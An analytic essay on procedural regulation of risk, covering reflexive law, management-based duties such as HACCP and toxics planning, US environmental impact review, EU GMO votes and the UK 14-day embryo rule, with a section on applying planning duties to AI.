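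The founders of the German labour courts wanted to protect workers from unjust dismissal, but the remedies mostly concerned the financial consequences of losing the job. The courts did lead larger firms to write more detailed internal rules, partly to avoid being sued. Blankenburg also cited German schools, where critics said that new participatory arrangements served mainly to deflect protest.

In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Teubner (1984) replied that he had never claimed reflexive law would stop the growth of legal regulation. He expected that growth to continue, though its quality might change. His other main reply was that not every procedural rule counts as reflexive law. He called it trivial to say that lawyers had used procedures for centuries, and asked which procedures could work in fields that lawmakers cannot control directly.

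To explain this, he borrowed the term "autopoiesis" from biology, where it describes a system that produces its own components. Lawyers justify decisions by citing rules, and those rules are valid because courts apply them in decisions. Lawyers therefore see business in legal terms. One might add that directors view law as a business matter and may treat a fine as just another cost. Legislators can prompt a company to reconsider how it decides, but they cannot determine what its directors conclude. Teubner compared the two sides to "black boxes". Neither can see inside the other, but each can observe the other's inputs and outputs and gradually learn what to expect.

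The reply about legal growth seems fair to me as a reading of the earlier article.

The other reply makes his theory harder to test, because a defender can always say that a failed procedure was never reflexive law. Neither reply addresses what Blankenburg's objection means for contested goals. If committees and judges fill in the detailed requirements later, they also decide how much harm is acceptable. The legislature has then avoided the choice, and anyone who wants to dispute that decision has to find out who made it.

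### Unequal, disputed and missing participants

Critics also doubt that procedures are neutral between the parties. Bonvin (2006), in *The Proceduralization of Standards*, argues that Habermas pays too little attention to people's unequal ability to argue and to the institutions in which they do it. His example is the contract that an unemployed person signs with a job centre, which is supposed to be a negotiated plan for finding work. The official has a target for the number of people to place and can withdraw benefits from anyone who refuses. As a result, even though the plan can still be described as an agreement, job-seekers often have to accept insecure short-term work.

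A public consultation can also favour one side. Almond argues that thin procedures favour whoever sets the agenda, because the range of possible outcomes is narrow from the start. In his account, the British government that took office in 2010 used consultation to turn its existing hostility to health and safety rules into policy, and to present that hostility as common sense.

The best reply is that a substantive rule, such as a legal limit of 1 in 10,000, also favours some people over others, and a procedure at least gives the losers a place to object. Some of the inequality can also be corrected, for example by paying for the residents to hire their own engineer. Teubner accepted that his approach fails where inequalities of power and information resist such efforts. He suggested that judges could then use broad standards such as "good faith" to imitate the result of a fairer process.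 But judges would need some idea of what a fair result looks like, which is again an independent standard. Bonvin concludes more directly that some principles, such as respect for human dignity, should not be negotiable.

Another difficulty is that people may carry their disagreement into the choice of procedure. Suppose 60 of 100 residents would accept the tank and 40 would not. The tank would be approved under majority rule but rejected if approval needed two-thirds. Residents can predict this, so the 60 will favor majority rule and the 40 will favor a two-thirds rule. Voting on which rule to use would raise the same question again. The British unions similarly refused to use procedures that they expected to work against them.

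People can reduce this problem by choosing the procedure before they know which decisions it will cover. A town that adopts a voting rule for the next 50 planning disputes cannot easily predict who will gain from it, and most residents can expect to win some of the time. This works well for ordinary politics but less well for a single large decision, where everyone already knows which side they are on. Some French-speaking theorists would instead keep every rule and institution permanently open to renegotiation. Bonvin fears this would favour the elites who are best at adapting to constant change.

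Finally, the people who bear the harm may not be taking part. A chlorine release could kill someone driving through the town, and a chemical in the groundwater could harm people not yet born. Under one of Habermas's principles, as Bonvin sets it out, a rule is valid only if everyone concerned could accept its foreseeable consequences. This includes people who are absent, so the participants have to guess what those people would accept.

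Defenders of procedures can answer that absent people can have representatives. Teubner gave the example of German consumer organisations, which speak for buyers who would never organise themselves. Legislation has the same problem, since a parliament that sets a numerical limit has no members from the future either. But future residents, unlike consumers, cannot complain if their representatives ignore them. Their representatives would need some standard for what future residents are owed, and the other participants may well dispute it.

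### When the case holds

The arguments for procedures are strongest where four conditions hold:

- People make similar decisions repeatedly, so they can learn from the results and today's losers may win later.
- They can reverse a decision that turns out badly.
- Those who may suffer the harm take part, or have someone who can speak for them effectively.
- Anyone affected can have the decision reopened when new evidence or a new argument appears.

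Insurance decisions often come close to meeting the conditions. An insurer that refuses to pay for a drug this year can pay for it next year if a trial shows better results. The conditions hold only in part, because the change may come too late for some patients, but the insurer will face thousands of similar decisions and can improve.

Decisions that risk severe and irreversible harm are much harder to correct through experience or appeal. People killed in a disaster cannot appeal the decision that allowed it. If the chosen level of risk allows one disaster every few centuries, the people who chose it would probably never learn from experience whether they had underestimated the risk. They could learn something from near misses and failed components, but not whether accepting the risk was right.

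However, a decision can be reversible even if the harm it allows is not. A regulator can withdraw a plant's permit at any time before an accident, but nobody can undo the accident. The right to reopen a decision is therefore useful if people can recognise the danger in time and someone has the power to stop the plant. It is much less useful if the harm builds up unseen, as when a long-lasting chemical seeps into groundwater for years before anyone asks for a review. Closing the plant at that point will not remove the chemical.

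For harms of this sort, it is hard to justify a level of risk only by showing that the right people followed the right steps. Rawls's mixed case is a more plausible model, with a firm outer limit on the harm and a procedure for choosing among the remaining options. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and people would disagree about it, as they did about the British and American nuclear limits. The procedure for choosing it would need to be unusually inclusive, because the people who lose the argument might not get another chance to win it.

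## How do rules on management work, and do they need an agreed goal?

Much of what researchers know about procedural rules comes from attempts to measure the effects of planning duties on American food processors, chemical plants and users of toxic substances. The results are mostly encouraging. But almost everyone in these cases wanted fewer poisonings and toxic releases, and it is less clear how well the same duties would work where people do not share a goal.

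### Food safety, step by step

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) is a system for planning food safety that regulators around the world have adopted. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) imposed it on meat and poultry processors in 1996. USDA inspectors had traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires HACCP for fish, and its *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001) extended the requirement to juice.

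Suppose a firm makes chicken pies. Coglianese and Lazer describe the duty in *Management-Based Regulation*, and for this firm it would go roughly as follows:

1. The firm draws a flow chart of production, from the arrival of the raw chicken onwards. It lists what could go wrong at each stage and assesses the risk.
2. It finds the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The oven is one, because heat kills Salmonella.
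3. It sets a limit for each control point. For the oven, it might decide that the centre of every pie must reach 75°C.
4. It decides how to check each limit and how often, perhaps with a probe in one pie from every tray.
5. It decides what to do when a pie misses the limit. It must find and remove the cause, bring the oven back under control, prevent a repeat and keep unsafe pies off the market.
6. It works out how to evaluate the plan as a whole.
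7. It keeps records that government inspectors can read.

The firm itself chooses the limit in step 3. A laboratory can tell it how many bacteria survive at 75°C, but not how many are acceptable, so a firm that chose 70°C might know that more would survive and accept that.

In practice, food processors have less freedom than this suggests. USDA adds its own performance standards for Salmonella and E. coli. Juice makers had to attain what Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* calls the "5-log performance standard". A 5-log reduction divides the number of harmful microbes by 10 five times:

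1,000,000 ÷ 10⁵ = 10

A tank that started with a million of them could therefore have no more than ten left. The juice maker plans how to achieve this reduction but does not choose its size. So HACCP is good evidence that planning can work alongside an official level, but much weaker evidence that it can replace one.

### When should a regulator require planning?

Instead of requiring a plan, USDA could order every pie factory to use the same oven, or test the pies and punish firms whose pies contain Salmonella. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules mainly where neither approach works well.

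Requiring all firms to use the same equipment works best if the firms are alike and their technology is stable, but food firms differ. The FDA observed that even among juice makers, "no two processors use the same source of incoming materials" or the same technique. USDA's rules cover products as different as raw minced beef and pizza with meat on it.

The government can rely on testing the product if it can measure the result cheaply. But fresh food may have to leave the factory before the laboratory results arrive, and inspectors can test only a few samples. Chemical accidents are even harder to regulate this way, because no simple test shows that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and most plants will not have a serious accident in any given year.

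Coglianese and Lazer's advice comes to this:

| | Result is cheap to measure | Result is costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike and technology is stable** | Require a result or prescribe equipment | Prescribe equipment |
| **Firms differ or technology changes** | Require a result | Require planning |

Planning makes sense in the last case because the firm usually knows its own process better than the government does. Having to plan may also lead the firm to discover something useful that it would not otherwise have looked for. For example, a manager who sees little chance of saving money by using less solvent may reasonably decide that the search would cost too much. If the law requires the search, the manager may find a change that benefits both the firm and the public.

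The recommendation also applies only if the government has a general understanding of its objective. Coglianese and Lazer take the purpose of a regulation as given and ask which kind of rule achieves it at the lowest cost. They do not claim that planning helps people decide what the purpose should be.

A general understanding does not require an agreed number, though. USDA could require HACCP without first settling how many cases of food poisoning a year were acceptable. It only had to know that fewer would be better. That agreement on a direction is enough for an inspector to criticise a firm that overlooked its refrigerators.

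Rules on management can also work for some contested goals. The owner of the chemical plant and the families across the road want different levels of risk, but both prefer a lower risk to a higher one. A duty to look for ways to reduce it could therefore help them both, though it does not settle how low the risk must go. Better management does not address the objections of people who oppose what the plant makes.

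### Why firms plan, and why they follow their plans

A firm that knows how to make safer pies may not want to spend the money to make them. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages.

In the first stage, the firm decides whether to plan, which costs Cp. If it does not plan, it faces an expected penalty of P1, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. For example, a £200,000 fine imposed on one offender in ten is an expected penalty of £20,000.

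In the second stage, the firm has a plan and knows M, the payoff from carrying it out. M is negative if the measures cost the firm more than they save. If the firm does not carry out the plan, it faces an expected penalty of P2. Before planning, the firm has only an estimate of the payoff, E(M).

There are then four scenarios, depending on what the firm would do if left alone:

| Scenario | Before planning | After planning | What the government has to enforce |
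|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planning looks worthwhile: E(M) > Cp | Implementation pays: M > 0 | Nothing |
| B | Planning looks too costly: E(M) < Cp | Implementation pays: M > 0 | Planning |
| C | Planning looks worthwhile: E(M) > Cp | Implementation loses money: M < 0 | Implementation |
| D | Planning looks too costly: E(M) < Cp | Implementation loses money: M < 0 | Both |

Voluntary programmes, such as the European Union's scheme for environmental management, are based on scenario A. Firms join because waste is often a sign of inefficiency. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is based on scenario B. It does not make firms follow their plans, but the hope is that they will find measures worth taking in their own interest.

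In scenario C, enforcement can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. Its expected payoff is $100,000, and it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the plan will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the government would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it:

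0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm now prefers not to look, and if it does look, it has a reason to hide what it finds. A government that wants to enforce implementation will therefore usually need to require some planning as well, if only to make the planning visible.

Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. Food safety is an example, because doctors can rarely trace an illness to a particular factory, so the factory bears little of the cost. According to NC State Extension's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)*, juice counts as adulterated under American law if the processor either has no proper HACCP system or does not implement it correctly.

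To see how large the penalties have to be, take a firm in scenario D with Cp = 2 and M = −5, in units of £10,000. For simplicity, suppose it can predict both numbers. It has these options:

| What the firm does | What it costs the firm |
|---|---|
| Does not plan | P1 |
| Plans but does nothing about it | 2 + P2 |
| Plans and carries out the plan | 2 + 5 = 7 |

Once the firm has spent 2 on a plan, it will carry the plan out only if P2, the penalty for not doing so, exceeds the 5 that carrying it out costs. If P2 is that high, obeying the law costs 7 in total, so the firm will plan only if P1, the penalty for not planning, exceeds 7. Penalties of P1 = 8 and P2 = 6 would be enough. If the government set P1 at 8 but left P2 at 3, the firm would write a plan, not carry it out, and pay 5 in total (2 for the plan and 3 for the penalty).

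### What if the plan says that nothing needs doing?

The firm could also write a plan concluding that its risk is already acceptable. Coglianese and Lazer do not include this option in their model, but one can add it.

This plan also costs 2, and that is all the firm pays. It avoids P1 because it has planned, and P2 because the plan contains nothing to carry out. A competitor that plans and installs new equipment pays 7. Raising the penalties does not help, since the firm avoids both. Raising P1 from 8 to 80 would only make a plan of this kind more attractive compared with not planning.

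It stops being cheap only if someone can call the plan inadequate and penalise the firm as though it had never planned. Let q be the chance that this happens. The firm then expects to pay 2 + q × P1, and it will prefer to do the work if:

2 + q × P1 > 7

With P1 = 8, q would have to be above 62.5 percent. With P1 = 20, it would have to be above 25 percent.

Inspectors can reject a plan because it gets the facts wrong. The pie firm may have left out its refrigerators, or underestimated how many bacteria survive in the oven. But if the firm has covered every hazard and made good estimates, inspectors can dispute only its conclusion. An inspector who thinks a risk of 1 in 10,000 is too high must then point to a lower figure, or at least a recognised practice. Without one, q is close to zero for a carefully written plan, even if the inspectors are excellent.

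The model therefore depends on an agreed acceptable level of harm more than it first appears to. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if regulators cannot evaluate the planning, firms will produce plans that minimise their own costs. They present this mainly as a problem of information and skill. But even better-informed inspectors would still struggle to evaluate the plans if nobody had set a level.

Regulators can reduce a firm's freedom by making the duty more detailed. Massachusetts requires little more than a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The EPA lists eight subjects that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, and requires refresher training at least every three years. The EPA's more detailed rules are easier to enforce but leave firms less room to find a cheaper solution.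 They also don't settle how much risk is acceptable, because a plant can cover all eight subjects and still accept a high risk.

Regulators can also approve each plan in advance. Canadian regulators do this for fish processors, while American regulators review the plans only after firms have started using them. To approve a plan, an official must decide whether its limits are good enough, so approval moves the choice of level from the firm to the official, who may have no more guidance on it than the firm had.

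### Do planning duties work where people agree on the goal?

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturers to plan how to control toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those that had to plan with those that did not. The plants that had to plan made larger cuts in their total toxic releases, measured in pounds. They were also more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution.

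This is better evidence than a simple fall in pollution, which might have happened anyway. But the states chose whether to adopt the laws, and those that did may also have had stricter inspectors or more demanding residents. Pounds are also a crude measure of harm. A plant that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen would appear to have improved.

The data also came from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used differences in when states adopted such programmes and what they contained, likewise found strong evidence that they can affect pollution. But it notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. For example, a manager who expects a check may start to report leaks that the plant used to leave out, so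 reported releases would rise even if actual releases had not.

Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey on the Massachusetts law in which about 80 percent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. Nobody had forced them to, which suggests that scenario B is fairly common. But a plant could count towards the 80 percent with one small project, or one it would have done anyway. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) gives some idea of what a project achieves, finding that projects to reduce pollution at its source cut releases of the targeted chemicals by an average of 9 to 16 percent in their first year.

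Massachusetts itself claimed much more for its law. Between 1990 and 1999, firms in the state cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 percent and their toxic emissions by 87 percent, and the state gave the law at least part of the credit. Emissions fell more than the national average. But many New England states did better than average, including some with no comparable law, so part of the improvement probably had other causes.

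The main evidence for meat and poultry comes from product samples USDA took before and after it introduced HACCP. Salmonella became about 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major food-borne bacteria also fell by a combined 23 percent nationwide between 1996 and 2001.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from planning. USDA introduced its Salmonella standards together with HACCP, so firms may have improved because they had to meet a limit. The plans were often poor, and in-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44. Even a bad plan may have made managers pay more attention to hygiene, or the standards may have caused most of the improvement.

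The best study of HACCP is Minor and Parrett's *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (2017), which used American records of food-borne illness from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a group that the rule did not affect. For example, if illnesses from juice fell by 60 percent and other illnesses fell by 20 percent, they would attribute only the difference of 40 percentage points to the rule. They estimated that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared well with its costs.

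The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which nobody can observe. The juice makers also had to achieve the 5-log reduction as well as write a plan, so the estimate is good evidence for the whole package, including an official level, but little evidence about planning alone.

The evidence on chemical accidents is the weakest, which is unfortunate because these accidents most resemble the disasters people fear from other technologies. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA adopted its rule only in 1992 and the EPA followed in 1996, so half of the period came before either rule. A few large explosions can also change the total for a decade. Coglianese and Lazer add that people generally accept that the two programmes improved safety practices, and that both industry and unions supported the rules.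 This evidence about practices and opinions is encouraging, but it is much harder to establish whether the chance of another Bhopal fell, and by how much.

All of these studies measure something that nearly everyone wanted less of, such as toxic releases, bacteria or illness, so it was possible to tell whether the rules had worked. The studies do not test whether planning would satisfy people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A 40 percent fall in claims would please the owner of a chemical plant, but the families across the road might still think the remaining risk was far too high.

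### What else do these rules depend on?

Results vary between studies and between firms. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash report research by Robert Kagan and his colleagues on paper mills in four countries. The managers ranged from "true believers", who looked for ways to do better than the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties, with most of the other types in between. A duty to plan would probably mean quite different things at these mills. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies can improve environmental performance but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as society's main protection.

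Gilad reviewed a wide range of research in *It runs in the family* and similarly concluded that procedural regulation tends to improve how organisations perform, but by varying amounts. Gilad then considered whether a version based on learning, which Christine Parker had developed under the name "meta-regulation", might do better. Meta-regulation broadly means that the state regulates how firms regulate themselves.

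Scott explains in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn?* that learning might help because no single agency has enough knowledge or power to control a whole industry. Regulators, firms and outside groups therefore have to find out what the others can do and what motivates them. A regulator might discover from several firms' plans that they all struggle with the same hazard, which a fixed checklist might never reveal, and then change what it asks of them.

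Gilad thought that this approach would have many advantages where regulators are unsure what to require, or where firms have long been breaking the rules. But it needs a rare combination of a highly capable regulator, a stable regulatory agenda and political support, and a dispute about the goal makes that even less likely. If one government prioritizes fewer accidents and the next prioritizes cheaper chemicals, the regulator's agenda will change before anyone has learned much.

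One of Scott's examples also shows how a state can enforce promises without agreeing on their content. Under a European Union directive, a business misleads its customers if it claims to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm commitment in it, but the directive sets no minimum content for the code. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this resembles a P2 without a P1. The directive gives a business a reason to keep its promises, and possibly also to promise less.

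### Do the conditions hold for AI?

More than 20 years after Coglianese's article with Lazer, he and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, proposed the same approach for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), they compare fixed rules to roadside barriers, which work only if someone knows in advance where the road will go. They prefer something like a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but requires a person to keep hold of the other end.

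Supporters of management-based rules think fixed rules would often fail to prevent the harm they target. For example, a regulator could forbid developers to use race as a variable, but a model might still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes. Under a management-based rule, the developer would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it and keep monitoring it after release. The tests might include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The developer might also have to show its records to regulators or outside auditors.

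In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

They accept some fixed rules. For instance, a law could require chatbots to give a crisis line's number to users who ask how to harm themselves. They cite Bennear's study and the one on juice as evidence that planning duties can reduce risk.

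AI as a whole easily meets Coglianese and Lazer's condition that regulated products differ. A program that detects skin cancer has little in common with one that recommends films. Frontier models are a less obvious case, because only a few companies make them, using broadly similar methods. But those methods change quickly, and the condition covers change over time as well as differences between firms. A rule that prescribed a particular way to train a model would probably soon be out of date.

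Results are also hard to measure, at least for general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulator could test an AI braking system as it tests any other brakes. But when people use a model for thousands of tasks, its harmful outputs may be too numerous to list and too hard for an outsider to monitor. As with chemical explosions, a year without a disaster would be very little evidence of safety.

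AI developers may lack the knowledge that makes planning useful. The pie firm understands its oven, but an AI developer may not know why its model behaves as it does, even if it knows more about the model than a regulator does. Coglianese and Crum describe how a model for reading chest X-rays might classify them by the timestamps in the corner of the image instead of the patient's chest. They see this as a reason to require planning, because the duty makes firms look for hidden harms. That seems right, but the pie firm mostly has to apply what it already knows, while an AI developer may have to do original research that might not be finished by the release date.

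Gilad's conditions also look hard to meet. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may comply only superficially unless someone audits them, so the government would need people who can judge companies' plans. The government's agenda has not been stable either. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for risk management of the most capable AI models, and President Trump later rescinded it.

The remaining condition is that the government broadly understands its objective, which it does for many uses of AI. People want cancer screening to miss fewer tumours and self-driving cars to hit fewer pedestrians. Coglianese and Crum also suggest comparing an AI system's mistakes with those of the people it would replace. This comparison gives a rough acceptable level of harm as well as a direction for improvement, since an AI driver that kills more people per mile than human drivers do is hard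 to defend.

Other uses are less clear. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to ask whether a firm's objectives match the regulator's. For a social media algorithm, they would also ask whether it only maximises the time people spend watching or balances several values in line with "overall social welfare". People who agree that the algorithm should do more than hold their attention may still disagree about how much offensive speech it should show. The regulator would have to take a side in that disagreement before it could say whether the firm's objectives matched its own.

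Most people agree that catastrophic risks from frontier models should be reduced, so in a weak sense there is an agreed goal. A duty to look for dangers and reduce them could be useful even without agreement on an acceptable level of harm. But comparison with human performance is little help in setting that level. Human drivers have a long accident record, so regulators can decide whether a machine should match or beat it, but no such record exists for a disaster caused by a new technology. A developer that declares its remaining risk acceptable therefore has no existing level to compare it with.

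## What happened when procedures were used to handle disputes over ends?

Planning duties helped food processors and chemical plants partly because nearly everyone wanted fewer poisonings and leaks. Governments have also used procedures when people wanted different things. American officials had to weigh a ski resort against a herd of deer, and European governments could not agree on whether to allow genetically modified crops. In Britain, Parliament had to decide what scientists may do with human embryos and, more recently, how well a car must drive itself. Someone set the acceptable level in each case, though it was not always easy to see who.

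### American environmental impact statements

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, a US federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before it builds, funds or approves it. If the effects may be significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement (EIS). For most of the law's history, the process ran roughly as follows:

1. The agency announces that it will prepare an EIS.
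2. It publishes a draft that covers the project's effects, the alternatives and possible ways to reduce the harm.
3. It asks other agencies, affected Native American tribes and the public for comments.
4. It publishes a final version that responds to opposing views.
5. It decides what to do.

NEPA sets no limit on the damage an agency may accept in the last step. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) showed the consequences. In 1978, a company had applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service studied five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time.

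The state's largest migratory deer herd, with more than 30,000 animals, wintered in the valley below. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15 percent, or about 4,500 deer, mainly because others would build on private land nearby. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50 percent. The Forest Service included the state's estimate in its study, stressed the uncertainty, and in 1984 approved a resort for 8,200 skiers.

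Opponents sued, and a court of appeals held that the Forest Service had to develop measures to protect the environment before it granted the permit, and had to analyse the worst case if it could not get good information about the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. Justice Stevens, who had also written the main opinion in the benzene case, explained that an agency must discuss ways to reduce the harm but need not adopt them. Once it had studied the effects properly, the Forest Service could have approved the resort despite the loss of "even 100 percent of the mule deer herd".

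Congress had set a firmer limit for some animals in the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise an endangered species. Mule deer were not endangered, so the Forest Service decided how many deer it was acceptable to lose for a ski resort.

The Court narrowed the duty further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after writing an EIS of more than 3,600 pages. A court of appeals cancelled the approval because the board had not sufficiently considered the extra drilling at one end and refining at the other. The justices reversed this ruling 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). They held that the board did not have to study those effects, and that judges should give agencies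 substantial deference. In his introduction, Justice Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review*, 2025).

Three of the eight justices reached the same result for a different reason. In their view, the board had no authority to reject the railway because of harm that oil companies would cause. The procedure therefore offers little to someone who objects to the railway because of the oil, since the board need not study the objection and, according to these three justices, could not have acted on it.

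A duty to study can still change what an agency does. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025), an agency that has to study effects on fish must hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will argue for them inside the agency.

Some statistical evidence also comes from *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016), which compared the oil and gas projects that companies first proposed in four western states with the versions that agencies approved. The approved versions did substantially less environmental damage, and most of the improvement came between the draft and final environmental impact statements. Agencies that considered more alternatives achieved larger reductions. Other laws and changes in technology may explain part of the improvement, but Ruple and Capone found that they could not explain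 all of it. Companies that expect officials to cut their projects back might also first ask for more than they want, which would make the reductions look larger than they were.

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025) examined 108 EIS processes over 22 years. Public comments led to substantive changes in 62 percent of them, but the agency switched to an entirely new preferred option in at most 11 percent. Commenting would therefore be more likely to help someone who wanted ski runs moved away from deer than someone who wanted no ski runs at all.

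Environmental impact statements (EISs) often take years, though people dispute how much of that time to blame on NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median time from the announcement to the final EIS of 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. These figures include periods when work stopped for other reasons, such as a change in the project. About 99 percent of NEPA reviews take a shorter form than an EIS.

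Lawsuits can add more time. A critical memo from the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) puts the average lawsuit over an EIS at 4.2 years, while the Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that agencies won 22 of 32 appeals outright in 2025 and completely lost only three. But a project may be delayed for years even if the agency wins. The board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025.

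NEPA meets some of Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair decision, since agencies publish their reasoning and people can challenge it. Judges check the agency's study but let the agency decide how much harm to accept, so opponents could delay a project without anyone deciding that it was too harmful.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

In the European Union, national governments vote on whether to authorise each genetically modified crop. A company needs this authorisation before anyone can grow the crop or sell it as food or animal feed. LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) sets out the early steps, and the whole procedure is roughly this:

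1. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the risks to health and the environment.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision based on EFSA's opinion.
3. A committee of national representatives votes on the draft. A qualified majority requires 55 percent of the member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
4. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, an appeal committee votes on it under the same rule.
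5. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission decides.

Suppose 16 of the 27 member states, with half of the EU's population, vote against a new maize, and the other 11 vote for it. The opponents have 59 percent of the states but too small a share of the population, so the official result is "no opinion". Agence Europe's *Due to a lack of sufficient majority* explains that this is the result even when most governments oppose the crop.

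A review on EU Monitor found that governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against an authorisation under the EU's 2003 regulation. The Commission still had to decide, and according to EUbusiness, it had little choice but to authorise the crops. EUbusiness also reported that this record of "no opinion" was unique among the thousands of decisions the EU makes by similar procedures each year.

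The European Parliament could object to the authorisations, but the Commission did not have to comply. Greens/EFA, a political group that opposes the authorisations, counted 36 objections from December 2015 onwards in *Thirty six objections and counting*. Governments had failed to reach a qualified majority in favour in 34 of these cases, and had not yet held the final vote in the other two.

One reason for the deadlock is that the procedure mostly addressed a question of fact, while much of the dispute was about values. EFSA can assess whether a maize is likely to harm people or wildlife, but it does not assess whether farmers should depend on a few seed companies or whether a country should keep its traditional farming. Another scientific opinion could not produce a majority when governments were voting on these other questions. In Klinke and Renn's terms, the EU used a method designed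 for uncertainty to respond to ambiguity.

In 2015, a new EU directive let each member state restrict or ban the growing of an authorised genetically modified crop on its own territory, for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. More than half of the member states soon used it for all or part of their territory. Governments could then act on their values without having to claim that the European Food Safety Authority had got the science wrong.

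This did not satisfy all the critics. Before the directive passed, Greens/EFA warned against making EU authorisations easier in exchange for easier national bans. The directive also covers only cultivation, so a country that bans farmers from growing a type of maize may still have to allow shops to sell it.

The latest reform exempts many plants from this procedure. It applies to new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, which can alter a plant without adding genes from an unrelated species. ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) reports that national governments adopted the reform in the Council on 21 April 2026. The European Parliament approved the same text on 17 June.

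The regulation divides these plants into two categories. According to the Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026), the first covers plants with a limited number and type of genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. National authorities will check whether a plant meets this description, and if it does, the law will treat it much like a conventional variety. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes that member states may still ban the cultivation of plants in the second category. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

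For the first category, legislators have replaced a vote on each plant with a general rule. Governments that could not reach a majority on individual crops reached one on this rule, though the comparison is not quite fair because many of them find gene-edited plants less objectionable than older genetically modified ones. Inf'OGM (2026), a critical French publication, describes the reform as the deregulation of most of the new plants. If that is right, the rule settles the matter largely in the companies' favour, but voters can at least see who made it.

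### Human embryos in Britain

People disagree more deeply about research on human embryos, and no experiment could resolve the disagreement. Some believe that an embryo has the moral status of a person from fertilisation, and others see it as a cluster of cells that could help doctors understand infertility.

The British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the problem. It reported in 1984, six years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The majority recommended allowing licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Three members opposed all such research. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

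A scientist who wants to study human embryos must apply to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) for a licence, because research without one is a crime. The authority considers whether the research serves a purpose that the Act allows and whether it really needs human embryos. It can refuse a project that would keep embryos for only three days, but it cannot license one that would keep them for 15, because the Act sets a time limit that the authority cannot change.

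The 14-day limit has some basis in biology. At around 14 days, the embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that is the first visible sign of the future body. After that, the embryo can generally no longer split into twins, which some people take to mean that an individual now exists. But people can know these facts and still think that research should stop earlier or later.

BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports that Warnock admitted the choice of 14 days was arbitrary, although she denied that the committee had drawn the number out of a hat. She defended it partly on the ground that "everyone can count up to 14". This argument has some force, because an inspector can check a limit in days just by reading the laboratory's records. If Parliament had instead banned research once an embryo became "too much like a person", every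 inspection could have reopened the moral dispute.

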